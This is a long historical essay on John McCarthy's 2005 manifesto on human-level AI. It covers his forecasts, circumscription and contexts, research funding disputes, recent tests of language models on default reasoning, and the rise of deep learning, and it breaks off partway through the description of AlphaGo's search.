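# John McCarthy's 2005 manifesto on human-level AI, and how its claims fared

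## What the 2005 manifesto said, and when McCarthy expected human-level AI

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later invented the programming language Lisp and founded Stanford University's AI laboratory. From 1958, he tried to give computer programs common sense using mathematical logic.

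McCarthy published a one-page piece, "The Future of AI—A Manifesto", in the Winter 2005 25th-anniversary issue of *AI Magazine*, the magazine of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In it he told his colleagues what they should aim for, named two things that no program could yet do, and said which approach he thought most promising.

McCarthy used *human-level AI* to mean programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. This definition and the following account of *logical AI* come from his introduction for lay readers, *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007). In logical AI, a program's knowledge consists of sentences of mathematical logic that state general facts about the world, the facts of its present situation, and its goals. The program chooses an action by inferring that it suits those goals. *Common sense* means everyday knowledge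 of objects, actions and other people, and the ability to reason with that knowledge when the facts are incomplete. McCarthy thought this was the area where AI was furthest from human level. A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, without anyone writing facts into the program.

### The claims on the page

McCarthy took human-level AI as the goal of the whole field, which was not a given in 2005. In slides dated March 23, 2004, McCarthy (2004) recalled that all the early workers in AI had aimed at human level, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals began only in the 1970s. He doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoff was on any path to human-level AI, and added that the researchers didn't claim it was.

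To show how far off the goal was, he named two missing abilities. One was playing Go, the East Asian board game, at master level. Chess programs already played like grandmasters, while Go programs were, in his words, "very bad players". He thought this was because they lacked a skill that human players have, which is to mentally divide the board into regions, analyse each one separately, and then work out how they interact. Human chess players do something similar, but a chess program can consider the position as a whole and make up for the missing skill with more computation, many millions of times as much in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. That substitution didn't work in Go. McCarthy called this a "scandalous weakness" that research would overcome sooner or later. Go mattered to him because it exposed a missing mechanism, so it is unclear what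 he should have concluded from a program that reached master level in another way.

The other missing ability was learning science from the Internet. In the abstract of *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, a Stanford lecture on November 2, 2005, McCarthy wrote that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. He thought the failure had pushed researchers towards much more limited goals, and towards ways of representing knowledge that could not express many facts "that even young children know". Two years later he still thought programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

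McCarthy wrote in the lecture abstract that researchers and funders should judge basic research in AI "according to whether it advances the goal of human level AI". MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, illustrates his point. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and, within its limits, did better than practising doctors. But it had no representation of patients, doctors, death or events happening in time, so its users had to supply all of that from their own common sense. McCarthy complained that people in the field had come to accept this division of labour, and had redefined AI so that humans kept the part of the job that a human-level program would have to do itself.

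The yardstick of whether research advances human-level AI is hard to apply, because a reviewer needs some idea of the route and nobody had one that was widely accepted. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a reminiscence from October 2006, McCarthy wrote that there was still no "well accepted plausible plan" for getting there. The yardstick can still rule things out. A reviewer who knows nothing about the route can notice that a system works only because a person decided beforehand what it needs to consider.

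McCarthy himself favored logic. In the 2004 slides he called it the most awkward approach, "except for all the others that have been tried". Its appeal was that if it led to human-level AI, people would understand how to represent the information needed to achieve goals. A learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level AI without its makers gaining that understanding.

McCarthy wrote in the manifesto that neural networks, the rival line of research, might also reach human level, but only after "big changes in approach". This was a settled opinion. The year before, he had written that imitations of biology such as neural nets "should work eventually", though their builders would have to take a more general approach. In 2006 he called it silly to propose abandoning either line of research and putting all resources into the other. In 2007 he described the two as in a race in which "both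 racers seem to be walking".

### The quarrel over money

McCarthy also appealed in the manifesto to two American funders by name, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which awards grants by peer review. Together they supplied about 85 percent of the roughly $1.1 billion that the federal government spent on university research in mathematics and computing in 2004, according to *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing on May 12, 2005. The committee had called the hearing because computer scientists were accusing DARPA of giving up on long-term research.

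DARPA's own figures supported them to a fair extent. Its total spending on computer science rose slightly between fiscal years 2001 and 2004, from $546 million to $583 million, while the universities' share fell 43 percent, from $214 million to $123 million. The agency had also begun to review projects every 12 to 18 months to decide whether to continue them, a short interval for fundamental work. Researchers turned to the NSF. Proposals to its computing directorate more than doubled in about four years, and the share that won funding fell to 16 percent, the lowest of any NSF directorate.

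DARPA funding fell less by the broader count in IEEE Spectrum's *US defense dollars for computer science plunge*, which included classified work and grants on which a university was a subcontractor. By that count, it fell from $215 million in 2002 to $161 million in 2004, or about a quarter. The magazine also reported that NSF funding for computing had doubled between 1999 and 2005, to nearly $500 million. Because NSF funding had grown while DARPA's shrank, the researchers' stronger complaint was about the kind of work DARPA would still fund.

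The Computing Research Association (CRA) listed five reasons that DARPA gave for the decline. Among them were more classified work, the end of a surveillance program that Congress had cancelled, and the view that work on intelligent software had matured from research to integration. University funding for intelligent software had fallen from about $28 million to about $8 million. McCarthy believed that the field still lacked its fundamental ideas. If he was right, DARPA was declaring the subject ready for engineering decades too early.

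McCarthy took part in the dispute himself. John Markoff of the *New York Times* broke the story on April 2, 2005, in an article that the House Committee on Science reprinted. Markoff noted that even during the Vietnam War DARPA had kept funding McCarthy's laboratory in the hills behind Stanford, which was trying to build machines to mimic human capabilities. McCarthy told him that American leadership in computing had benefited more from the longer-term work "than from the deliverables". Robert Kahn, a former DARPA official who helped design the Internet's basic protocol, disagreed, saying that the agency was under pressure to be relevant and that times had changed.

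In the manifesto, McCarthy comments on the "AI winter", the slump in funding and confidence that hit the field in the 1980s. In slides from 2006, he blamed the rush for applications and said that lack of money had not been the main problem. On that view, a larger DARPA budget tied to the same deliverables would have done little for human-level AI.

### Nilsson's alternative measure

Other contributors to the anniversary issue also asked how the field should measure its progress. The usual answer was Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, looked for tests that would do more to help researchers make progress. Nils Nilsson, another founder of the field and also at Stanford, proposed an "employment test". According to the Foresight Institute's blog post *robo habilis*, which quotes his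 article at length, the test requires AI programs to perform the jobs humans ordinarily do, and measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction they can do acceptably.

Nilsson meant ordinary jobs. His sample from a national list of vacancies included computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those, and he replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant: "After all, humans do all of those things." *What is AGI?* (2013), a primer from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, explains that Nilsson later accepted the potential to automate a job completely as enough, so that the test would not depend on whether employers actually automated it.

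Nilsson and McCarthy both wanted human-level AI and complained that little work was being done towards it. Nilsson (2008) was still making this complaint three years after the manifesto, in the lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. They differed over what counts as progress. Nilsson's measure yields a number and does not depend on method, so a machine that did a paralegal's work by brute force would still count. McCarthy cared a good deal about method. He held that whenever computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, their designers have failed to understand how to do the task efficiently. A field could therefore score well on Nilsson's measure while McCarthy continued to criticize it, as chess had already shown.

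### When he expected it

The manifesto contains no date for human-level AI. McCarthy's views on timing come from elsewhere, mostly from the three years around it.

McCarthy may once have been much bolder in his predictions. The roboticist Hans Moravec claimed in 1988 that McCarthy had founded the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, repeats the claim in a review of old AI forecasts. But it is weak evidence, because it is Moravec's recollection 25 years later.

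By 2004 McCarthy no longer had such confidence. In his slides, he answered the question of when human-level AI would arrive with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." In July 2006, at a Dartmouth conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the original workshop, someone asked the surviving participants what AI would be like in another fifty years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Among his old colleagues, Oliver Selfridge thought machines would still fall short of human level by then, Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination.

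McCarthy returned to the question of timing twice in 2007. In his introduction for lay readers, he wrote that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were required, "and therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved". In a journal article, *From here to human-level AI*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that human-level AI would be achieved, but that new ideas were almost certainly needed, so nobody could reliably predict a date. He repeated the range of five to five hundred years and added: "I'd be inclined to bet on this 21st century." The abstract of a late-1990s version, McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI*, is nearly the same as the 2007 abstract but has no sentence about timing.

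His reason hardly changed over these years. He thought the obstacle was a shortage of ideas, and trends can't predict when someone will have an idea. His estimate could range from five to 500 years because the missing insight might come soon, or several equally hard insights might be needed. He rejected forecasts that treated AI as growing at a steady rate. He answered "No" to the question of whether AI had a "Moore's law," with performance doubling every two years, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed to believe. Kurzweil, who was also at Dartmouth in 2006, was confident that a machine would be able to pass Turing's test within 25 years.

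McCarthy said that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but also that it was likely by 2056. Whether these remarks are consistent depends on how one reads his 2004 range of 5 to 500 years. Because the ends of the range differ by a factor of a hundred, it is more naturally read as a statement about orders of magnitude, with a wait of 5 to 50 years as probable as one of 50 to 500. The probability of arrival within *t* years is then ln(*t*/5) / ln(100), which gives 50 percent at 50 years, about 51 percent by 2056, and about 64 percent by 2100. If his belief was instead spread evenly over every year in the range, the chance by 2056 was under 10 percent, and he contradicted himself two years later. As far as anyone knows, McCarthy did no such calculation, but it shows that his remarks could all reflect one consistent view. "Likely" was perhaps a little strong for a 51 percent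 chance, and his bet on the century was safer.

McCarthy supported his optimism by arguing that understanding intelligence is a difficult scientific problem, that science has solved many difficult problems, and that humans can make computers do anything that humans can do. If he was right, human-level AI will come eventually, but his argument gives no basis for judging whether it will come before 2056 or before 2100. His remarks about dates are therefore best read as an experienced researcher's hunches.

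McCarthy took more of a risk when he said what would not be enough. In the 2004 slides he asked whether "more of the same" would do it, such as the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more axioms of the same kind in Cyc, or bigger neural nets. He answered "No" to all three, softening this only slightly by adding that "most likely we need fundamental new ideas". In 2007 he went further on speed, saying he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He found Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts written in a logical language, "large but spotty", even though it shared his logic-based approach. He also doubted his own work, telling his 2004 audience that he would present his ideas, "but most likely they are not enough."

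## The logical programme behind the manifesto, 1959 to 2007

The ideas that McCarthy expected to fall short were mostly extensions to mathematical logic. He gave them only two sentences in the manifesto and did not explain what he meant by nonmonotonic reasoning, concepts and contexts as objects, or reflection schemas. They all address difficulties in applying logic to everyday matters, which were already visible in his first paper on the subject.

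### The advice taker and its critic

McCarthy presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a conference in Teddington, England, in 1958, and it appeared in print in 1959. He proposed a program called the advice taker, whose behavior people could improve just by telling it things. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough class of immediate consequences of what people told it and what it already knew. In his worked example, someone is sitting at a desk at home, has a car, and wants to get to the airport. Premises such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home) lead in about two dozen steps to the conclusion do(go(desk, car, walking)), or "walk to your car".

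Storing knowledge as sentences is useful because a sentence isn't tied to one purpose. *The Advice Taker Revisited* (McCarthy, 2003) gives the example that colliding objects make a noise. This fact helps someone who wants to make a noise, avoid one, explain why there wasn't one, or design a quiet car. A programmer who instead writes a procedure for one of these tasks has to start again for the next.

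In *Discussion of the Paper*, the exchange printed with McCarthy's paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the conclusion didn't follow from the premises, because a taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might do better to cancel the flight. McCarthy had also left out time. A sound version of the argument, Bar-Hillel said, would be many orders of magnitude more complex. Above all, he wanted to know how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed as premises. He did not think any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

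McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, and he agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model. But he argued that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale, and that solving them would make it easy to add complexity. He spent much of the next fifty years working on those difficulties.

### Measuring a building with a barometer

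Bar-Hillel's question about relevance became central to McCarthy's programme. Someone who calculates a comet's path usually decides beforehand to include gravity and ignore the gas escaping from the comet. McCarthy called this a *bounded informatic situation*, in which a person has already chosen which phenomena to consider and has to make a new theory if others turn out to matter. He thought almost all experimental work in AI was of this kind. People normally live in what he called the *common sense informatic situation*, in which the known facts are incomplete, many concepts have no exact definition, and nobody can say beforehand which facts will matter.

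He liked to illustrate this with an exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner wants the student to read the barometer at the bottom and the top. Mercury is roughly 11,000 times as dense as air, so it falls one millimetre for about every 11 metres of height. But a student might instead propose dropping the barometer from the roof and timing the fall, lowering it on a string and measuring the string, or comparing its shadow with the building's. Another might offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height, or ignore it, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

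A program that grades these answers would need physics for some of them, such as Galileo's law of falling bodies, but it could not apply even that law without ordinary knowledge of buildings and their roofs. To grade the answer involving the janitor, it would need to know about janitors. No list drawn up in advance would cover everything students might think of.

The student who gives the expected answer has also inferred that this is a physics exam and so the barometer is there to measure air pressure. McCarthy thought people generally get from an open situation to a bounded one this way, by inferring that only the phenomena that appear relevant are relevant. One further fact can overturn such an inference, so he needed a logic that lets a program withdraw a conclusion.

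Many people told McCarthy that probability theory could do the job. *What Artificial Intelligence Needs from Symbolic Logic* (McCarthy, 2006) answered with the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. Anyone who attempts it assumes that there is no bridge and nothing wrong with the boat. Probabilities are assigned over a set of possibilities, and someone has to decide, usually without noticing, whether that set includes bridges. Probability theory doesn't settle that choice, though it has many uses once the choice is made.

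### Circumscription, birds and penguins

Ordinary logic is *monotonic*, meaning that if a conclusion follows from some set of sentences, it still follows when you add more. But in everyday reasoning, you might conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when you learn that it is a penguin. In the late 1970s, McCarthy introduced a method for such reasoning called *circumscription*, which assumes that there are as few abnormal things as the axioms allow.

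Write the axioms as A(ab, Z), where *ab* is the predicate "is abnormal" and Z stands for the predicates whose truth may vary while we look for the fewest abnormalities. All other predicates stay fixed. Circumscription replaces the axioms with a stronger statement:

A(ab, Z) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀Z′ [A(ab′, Z′) → ¬(ab′ < ab)]

Here ab′ < ab means that everything abnormal under ab′ is also abnormal under ab, but not the other way round. So the formula means that the axioms hold, and that they cannot hold with some of the abnormalities removed and none added.

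A penguin is an abnormal bird in its flying but may be quite normal in other ways, so McCarthy applied *ab* to aspects of things. His axioms about flying, from the 2004 slides, are these:

1. ¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x). Things normally don't fly.
2. bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x)). Birds are abnormal in that respect.
3. bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x). Birds normally fly.
4. penguin(x) → bird(x). Penguins are birds.
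5. penguin(x) → ab(aspect2(x)). Penguins are abnormal birds.
6. penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x). Penguins normally don't fly.

Ordinary logic can prove almost nothing about flying from these axioms, because any sparrow might be abnormal in some unmentioned way. Circumscription removes that possibility. Here it lets *flies* vary and holds *bird* and *penguin* fixed. Axiom 2 makes aspect1 of every bird abnormal, and axiom 5 makes aspect2 of every penguin abnormal. Every way of satisfying the axioms includes these abnormalities.

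Do the axioms require any others? Suppose there are none, and suppose that the things that fly are exactly the birds that aren't penguins. Then all six axioms hold, as one can check line by line. So this is the smallest possible set of abnormalities, provided that different aspects count as different objects. The rest is ordinary deduction. Something that isn't a bird is normal in aspect1, so by axiom 1 it doesn't fly. A bird that isn't a penguin is normal in aspect2, so by axiom 3 it flies. A penguin is normal in aspect3, so by axiom 6 it doesn't. Therefore

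flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x)

and exactly the birds that are not penguins fly.

Bats can be added with two axioms from McCarthy's 2006 slides: bats are abnormal in aspect1, and a bat that is normal in a new aspect4 flies. Circumscribing the enlarged set implies that the things that fly are the bats and the birds that aren't penguins (assuming no bat is a penguin). The earlier conclusion that only birds fly no longer follows, although the original axioms are unchanged.

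The same thing happens with individuals. From the facts that Tweety is a bird and not a penguin, a program infers that Tweety flies. If the program is then told that Tweety has a broken wing and is therefore abnormal in aspect2, axiom 3 no longer applies. No other axiom settles the question, so the program withdraws its conclusion and can't infer whether Tweety flies.

Circumscription requires its user to choose which predicates can vary, and the choice affects what the program infers. If *penguin* is fixed and the program is given only that Tweety is a bird, it can't infer that Tweety flies, because Tweety might be a penguin. If *penguin* can vary too, the program infers that Tweety flies, but also that there are no penguins anywhere, since each one would add an abnormality.

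### Concepts, contexts and reflection schemas

Suppose Mike and Mary share a telephone, and Pat knows Mike's number but not Mary's. Ordinary logic lets you substitute one equal thing for another. This works for dialling, because anyone who dials Mike's number has also dialled Mary's. But the same substitution turns "Pat knows Mike's number" into "Pat knows Mary's number", which is false.

The logician Gottlob Frege discussed this problem in 1892, and the usual remedy is to change the logic by adding special operators for knowledge and restricting substitution inside them. McCarthy (2000), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, left the logic alone and added objects to it. Besides Mike there is the concept of Mike, and besides the telephone number there is the concept of Mike's telephone number. This is *reification*, which means making a thing out of something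 so that sentences can refer to it. In his slides he marked concepts by doubling the first letter:

- Telephone(Mike) = Telephone(Mary)
- TTelephone(MMike) ≠ TTelephone(MMary)
- Knows(Pat, TTelephone(MMike)) ∧ ¬Knows(Pat, TTelephone(MMary))

Pat's knowledge concerns two different concepts of the same number, so a program cannot substitute one for the other just because the numbers are equal. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, it would need a further premise, such as that Pat knows the two numbers are the same. A program that can represent this distinction can work out whom to ask for a number, and who could dial it without asking. McCarthy declined to say what a concept is, and wrote that a reader nervous about the question "will have to remain nervous". He also did not give a full set of axioms.

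McCarthy also treated contexts as objects. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy (2000) wrote ist(c, p) for "proposition p is true in context c". His example uses two men named Oliver Wendell Holmes. "Holmes" is a judge in the context of American legal history and a poet in the context of American literary history. A program that stored both facts without their contexts would confuse the two men. Treating contexts as objects allows an outer context to hold both facts, along with the fact that the poet was the judge's father.

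McCarthy also gave a more practical example. An Air Force database and a General Electric database list different prices for the same jet engine, because the Air Force price includes a kit of spare parts. A sentence in an outer context can state that the Air Force price equals General Electric's price for the engine plus its price for the kit. A program can then use both databases without treating either as wrong. McCarthy's student R. V. Guha built contexts into Cyc, but McCarthy told his 2004 audience it was "too bad" that the approach "hasn't been popular."

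A program that holds sentences about propositions and contexts also needs a way to draw conclusions about the world from them. The rules that allow this are called *reflection schemas*. Each is a pattern with one instance for every sentence or context it covers. The simplest has the form "the sentence 'S' is true if and only if S".

McCarthy's theory of concepts contains axioms that let a program move from facts about what someone knows to facts about the world. Suppose a program has the information that Pat knows that Mike's number is 333-3333. The axioms define the proposition that Pat knows Q as the conjunction of Q and the proposition that Pat knows whether Q, so if Pat knows Q, Q is true. They also state that if it is true that two concepts are equal, the concepts denote the same thing. The program can therefore infer that Mike's number is 333-3333, and dial it. It can't infer from the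 number alone that Pat knows it. The axioms also let a program accept that Pegasus is a horse without accepting that Pegasus exists, because the step from a concept to a thing requires that the concept denote something.

The corresponding step for contexts is to enter one. A program told that Holmes is a poet in the context of literary history can enter that context, reason with the plain sentence "Holmes is a poet", and leave with its conclusions. McCarthy guessed that a generally intelligent logical program would need only monotonic and nonmonotonic reasoning and a way to enter and leave contexts, with particular functions and predicates handling the rest. Reflection needs limits, however. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that "this sentence is false" produces a contradiction if a language can name all its own sentences and the simple schema holds for every one of them.

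### How the programme fared

In his late-1990s article on the road to human-level AI, McCarthy described the success of nonmonotonic logic in formalizing actions and their effects as "moderate". He couldn't tell whether it needed a better choice of concepts or a different nonmonotonic formalism. In 1986 he had hoped that simple abnormality theories, like the one about penguins, would be enough for everything. "That didn't work out when I tried it," he wrote, and by 2006 he stated that they were insufficient.

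The Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1986, shows how such theories fail. Someone holding a loaded gun waits a moment and then fires at a victim. The axioms state that firing a loaded gun kills, and that facts persist from one moment to the next unless something is abnormal. In the expected outcome, the only abnormality is that the victim stops being alive. But the axioms also permit an outcome in which the victim survives because the gun unloads itself during the wait, which is also a single abnormality. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription can't choose between the two outcomes, and a program can't conclude that the victim dies. By 2000 McCarthy could report that newer formalizations handled the problem, though they were no longer the simple theories he had hoped for.

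The worst failure was in controlling search. A general theorem-proving program has far too many possible inferences at each step. McCarthy claimed in 1959 that the advice taker would accept advice about which ones to make in the form of sentences, like any other advice. If that worked, a program could infer new advice, so nobody would have to build all of it in. Almost 40 years later he wrote that "neither I nor anyone else has been able to get a start" on this. By then he hoped for a general reasoner that, with good advice, would run at perhaps a twentieth of the speed of a special-purpose program. He credited Josefina Sierra with some progress around 1998, on problems such as stacking blocks. In December 2006 he still called the ability to describe reasoning strategies for a particular subject the "biggest unmet requirement" of logical AI.

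In 1969 Cordell Green wrote a program that decided what to do by proving theorems, much as McCarthy had proposed, but it was very slow. Its successors, such as the planning system STRIPS, gained speed by limiting the kinds of facts a robot could take into account. So the narrowing of the field's goals that McCarthy complained about in the manifesto was partly a response to his own approach being too slow.

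Bar-Hillel's 1958 assessment holds up well against this record. He had called the gap between the programme and its execution enormous, and said that picking out the relevant facts was the decisive problem. In 2000, McCarthy wrote about how a program should limit the phenomena it considers, and offered "a confession that I don't know these techniques". He had replied to Bar-Hillel that complexity would be easy to add after the conceptual difficulties were solved, but they weren't solved, so that claim was never really tested.

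### Language models on defaults and exceptions

McCarthy thought any approach to human-level AI would face the problems he had listed, whether or not it used logic. It is therefore fair to test language models on them. These models are neural networks trained to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions.

Large language models do well on textbook cases. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on standard patterns from the nonmonotonic logic literature, including one in which Tweety turns out to be a penguin. The best model was right about 96 percent of the time on the uncontroversial patterns, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But many models treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly".

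*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions during a conversation. Its 900 generated conversations are about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so models can't rely on remembered facts, such as that penguins don't fly. Each conversation gives the model some general rules and a question about whether a conclusion holds, then adds one fact at a time and repeats the question. A separate program works out the correct answer at every step.

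Most of the nine models kept their conclusions when new facts supported them, but often failed to revise them when new facts defeated them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was the most extreme case, answering correctly on default rules about 97 percent of the time when the new fact supported its conclusion and 3.5 percent of the time when the new fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini recognized 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer correctly in only 20 percent of those cases.

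The 3.5 percent figure may overstate how often GPT-5.1 fails to revise its conclusions. The scoring treats a defeated conclusion as false, so a model that changes its answer to "unknown" gets no credit, even though McCarthy's axioms also leave it unknown whether Tweety can fly with a broken wing. By a different measure, GPT-5.1 kept its original answer in 43 percent of the conversations where the correct answer changed, which is still high. Letting Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, reason at length before answering cut the gap between its results on supporting and defeating facts from 67 percentage points to about one. But such reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and had a gap of 67 points.

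*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) came even closer to circumscription. Each of its 600 problems describes several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects and gives a default rule with an abnormality predicate, like McCarthy's *ab*. The model must write one formula defining which objects are abnormal, so that the rule holds in every world. Calling every object abnormal would trivially satisfy the rule, so Batzoglou also counted how many more exceptions the formula made than the minimum computed by a solver. He then tested the formula on five new worlds of the same kind.

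Claude Opus 4.6's formulas worked in all the worlds it was shown for 98.8 percent of the problems, but in all the fresh worlds for only 62.2 percent. GPT-5.4 fell from 85.2 to 24.8 percent. It had come closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its formulas were on average more than four times as long as Claude's, which suggests that it was often handling cases individually instead of finding a general rule. Grok 4.1 Fast, with shorter formulas and more exceptions, held up best in the fresh worlds, at 82.2 percent. The models were all available by early March 2026, and each had one attempt, with no chance to revise its formula after the solver checked it.

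Access to a solver helps language models. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), models translated problems into answer set programming, a nonmonotonic logic related to circumscription, and a solver did the inference. On problems with defaults and exceptions, this worked much better than translating into a monotonic logic. Most of the improvement came from letting the models correct their programs repeatedly, which largely removed the need for people to add knowledge of each subject by hand.

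## Deep learning reaches the two missing abilities, 2006 to 2026

In 2005, few people believed in the line of research that led to language models. Researchers expected neural networks with many layers to be the most capable kind, but had great difficulty training them. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) overcame this difficulty by training one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the training images, and its outputs became the training data for the next layer. A final pass adjusted all the weights together. Their network misread 1.25 percent of 10,000 handwritten digits, compared with 1.5 percent for the best conventional networks not tailored to the task. The margin was small, but the network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, and it trained quickly.

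The journal accepted the paper on November 8, 2005, six days after McCarthy's Stanford lecture. Osindero spoke about this kind of network at Dartmouth the following July, at the conference where McCarthy gave his forecast for 2056.

Most of the field accepted deep learning only after a 2012 contest in labelling photographs from ImageNet, a huge collection of pictures. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new prologue, describes the winning network, now known as AlexNet. Given five guesses per picture from 1,000 categories, AlexNet got all five wrong for 15.3 percent of pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million pictures. Training took five or six days on a computer with two graphics cards. The computer was in Krizhevsky's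 bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025).

AlexNet did not use the layer-by-layer method of 2006. It started from random weights and used backpropagation, a 1980s algorithm that works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it. In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues explain that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computation. This counts against McCarthy, who in 2004 had asked whether bigger neural nets would be enough and answered "No". The team contributed new techniques, including a simpler type of unit that trained several times faster, but they also expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

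*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. Many earlier networks for text processed a sentence one word after another. The transformer processes all the words of its input at once, which makes the work easy to spread over many chips. It updates its representation of each word with a weighted mixture of information from the others, and training sets how it calculates the weights. The transformer beat the best previous systems at translating English into German and took much less time to train.

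### Who paid for it

McCarthy's plea for basic research looks sound in light of this history, although the decisive early support came from outside the two American agencies he addressed. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) had backed Hinton since 1987, and in 2004 it agreed to start a programme under him on how brains learn and how to build machines that learn in similar ways. In CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, Sandusky (2024) quotes one of its directors as saying that "curiosity-based science" is at the heart of its mission. The acknowledgements in the 2006 paper also include Canadian public funders and a British charity, the Gatsby Foundation.

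CIFAR tells this story to its own advantage. Members of its group have credited it with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber called this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He pointed to earlier work that others had funded. His own laboratory in Switzerland won four image-recognition contests in 2011 with a network trained on graphics cards. McCarthy's case doesn't depend on who deserves the credit, since both sides describe years of research with little prospect of a product.

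ImageNet was also a doubtful academic venture when Fei-Fei Li began building it as a new assistant professor with limited resources. According to Princeton Engineering's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*, most people wondered why collecting a dataset would be intellectually interesting.

McCarthy's yardstick is harder to defend than his plea. CIFAR's programme would have met the yardstick as he worded it, because it aimed at machines that learn as people do. But McCarthy also wanted researchers to understand the mechanisms they built. The leading computer vision conference once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another member of Hinton's group, because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A reviewer who shared McCarthy's preference for mechanisms that researchers understand could easily have agreed with the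 rejection.

Public and charitable money funded the research while it had little commercial value. After 2012 companies took over much of the funding and paid to make the networks enormously larger. Google bought the firm that AlexNet's three creators had formed, and six of the transformer paper's eight authors listed Google addresses. Li told Scientific American that American federal investment in science had not increased for many years, while computing power, data and talent were rapidly concentrating in the private sector.

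### Go and the missing mechanism

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points. A connected group of stones comes off the board when the opponent has filled all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *AI as Sport*, a review of a book on computer chess, McCarthy (1997) wrote that dividing a position into parts is "absolutely necessary for Go". Doing so greatly reduces the search. Suppose there are four separate fights with ten sensible moves in each. Looking eight moves ahead on the whole board means examining 40⁸ sequences, or about 6.6 trillion. Searching each fight separately to the same depth means examining 4 × 10⁸, about 16,000 times fewer, though the player still has to combine the results.

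McCarthy's review also discussed *forward pruning*, which means discarding most moves without examining them. Chess programs had largely given it up around 1969, because it sometimes discarded good moves and a chess position offers only about 40 moves to examine. A Go position can offer 361, so even a fast computer has to prune. In 2004 McCarthy said that work on dividing positions had "hardly started", and set the goal of programs that search no more than humans do.

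Go programs became strong amateurs after 2006 by another route. They played thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position and concentrated on the moves that won most often. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, added neural networks to this kind of search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe how they trained the result, AlphaGo:

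1. A *policy network* learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It predicted 57 percent of moves correctly.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its winning moves more likely. It came to beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.
3. A *value network* learned to estimate who would win from a given position. Its training data were another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

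During a game, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position already in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

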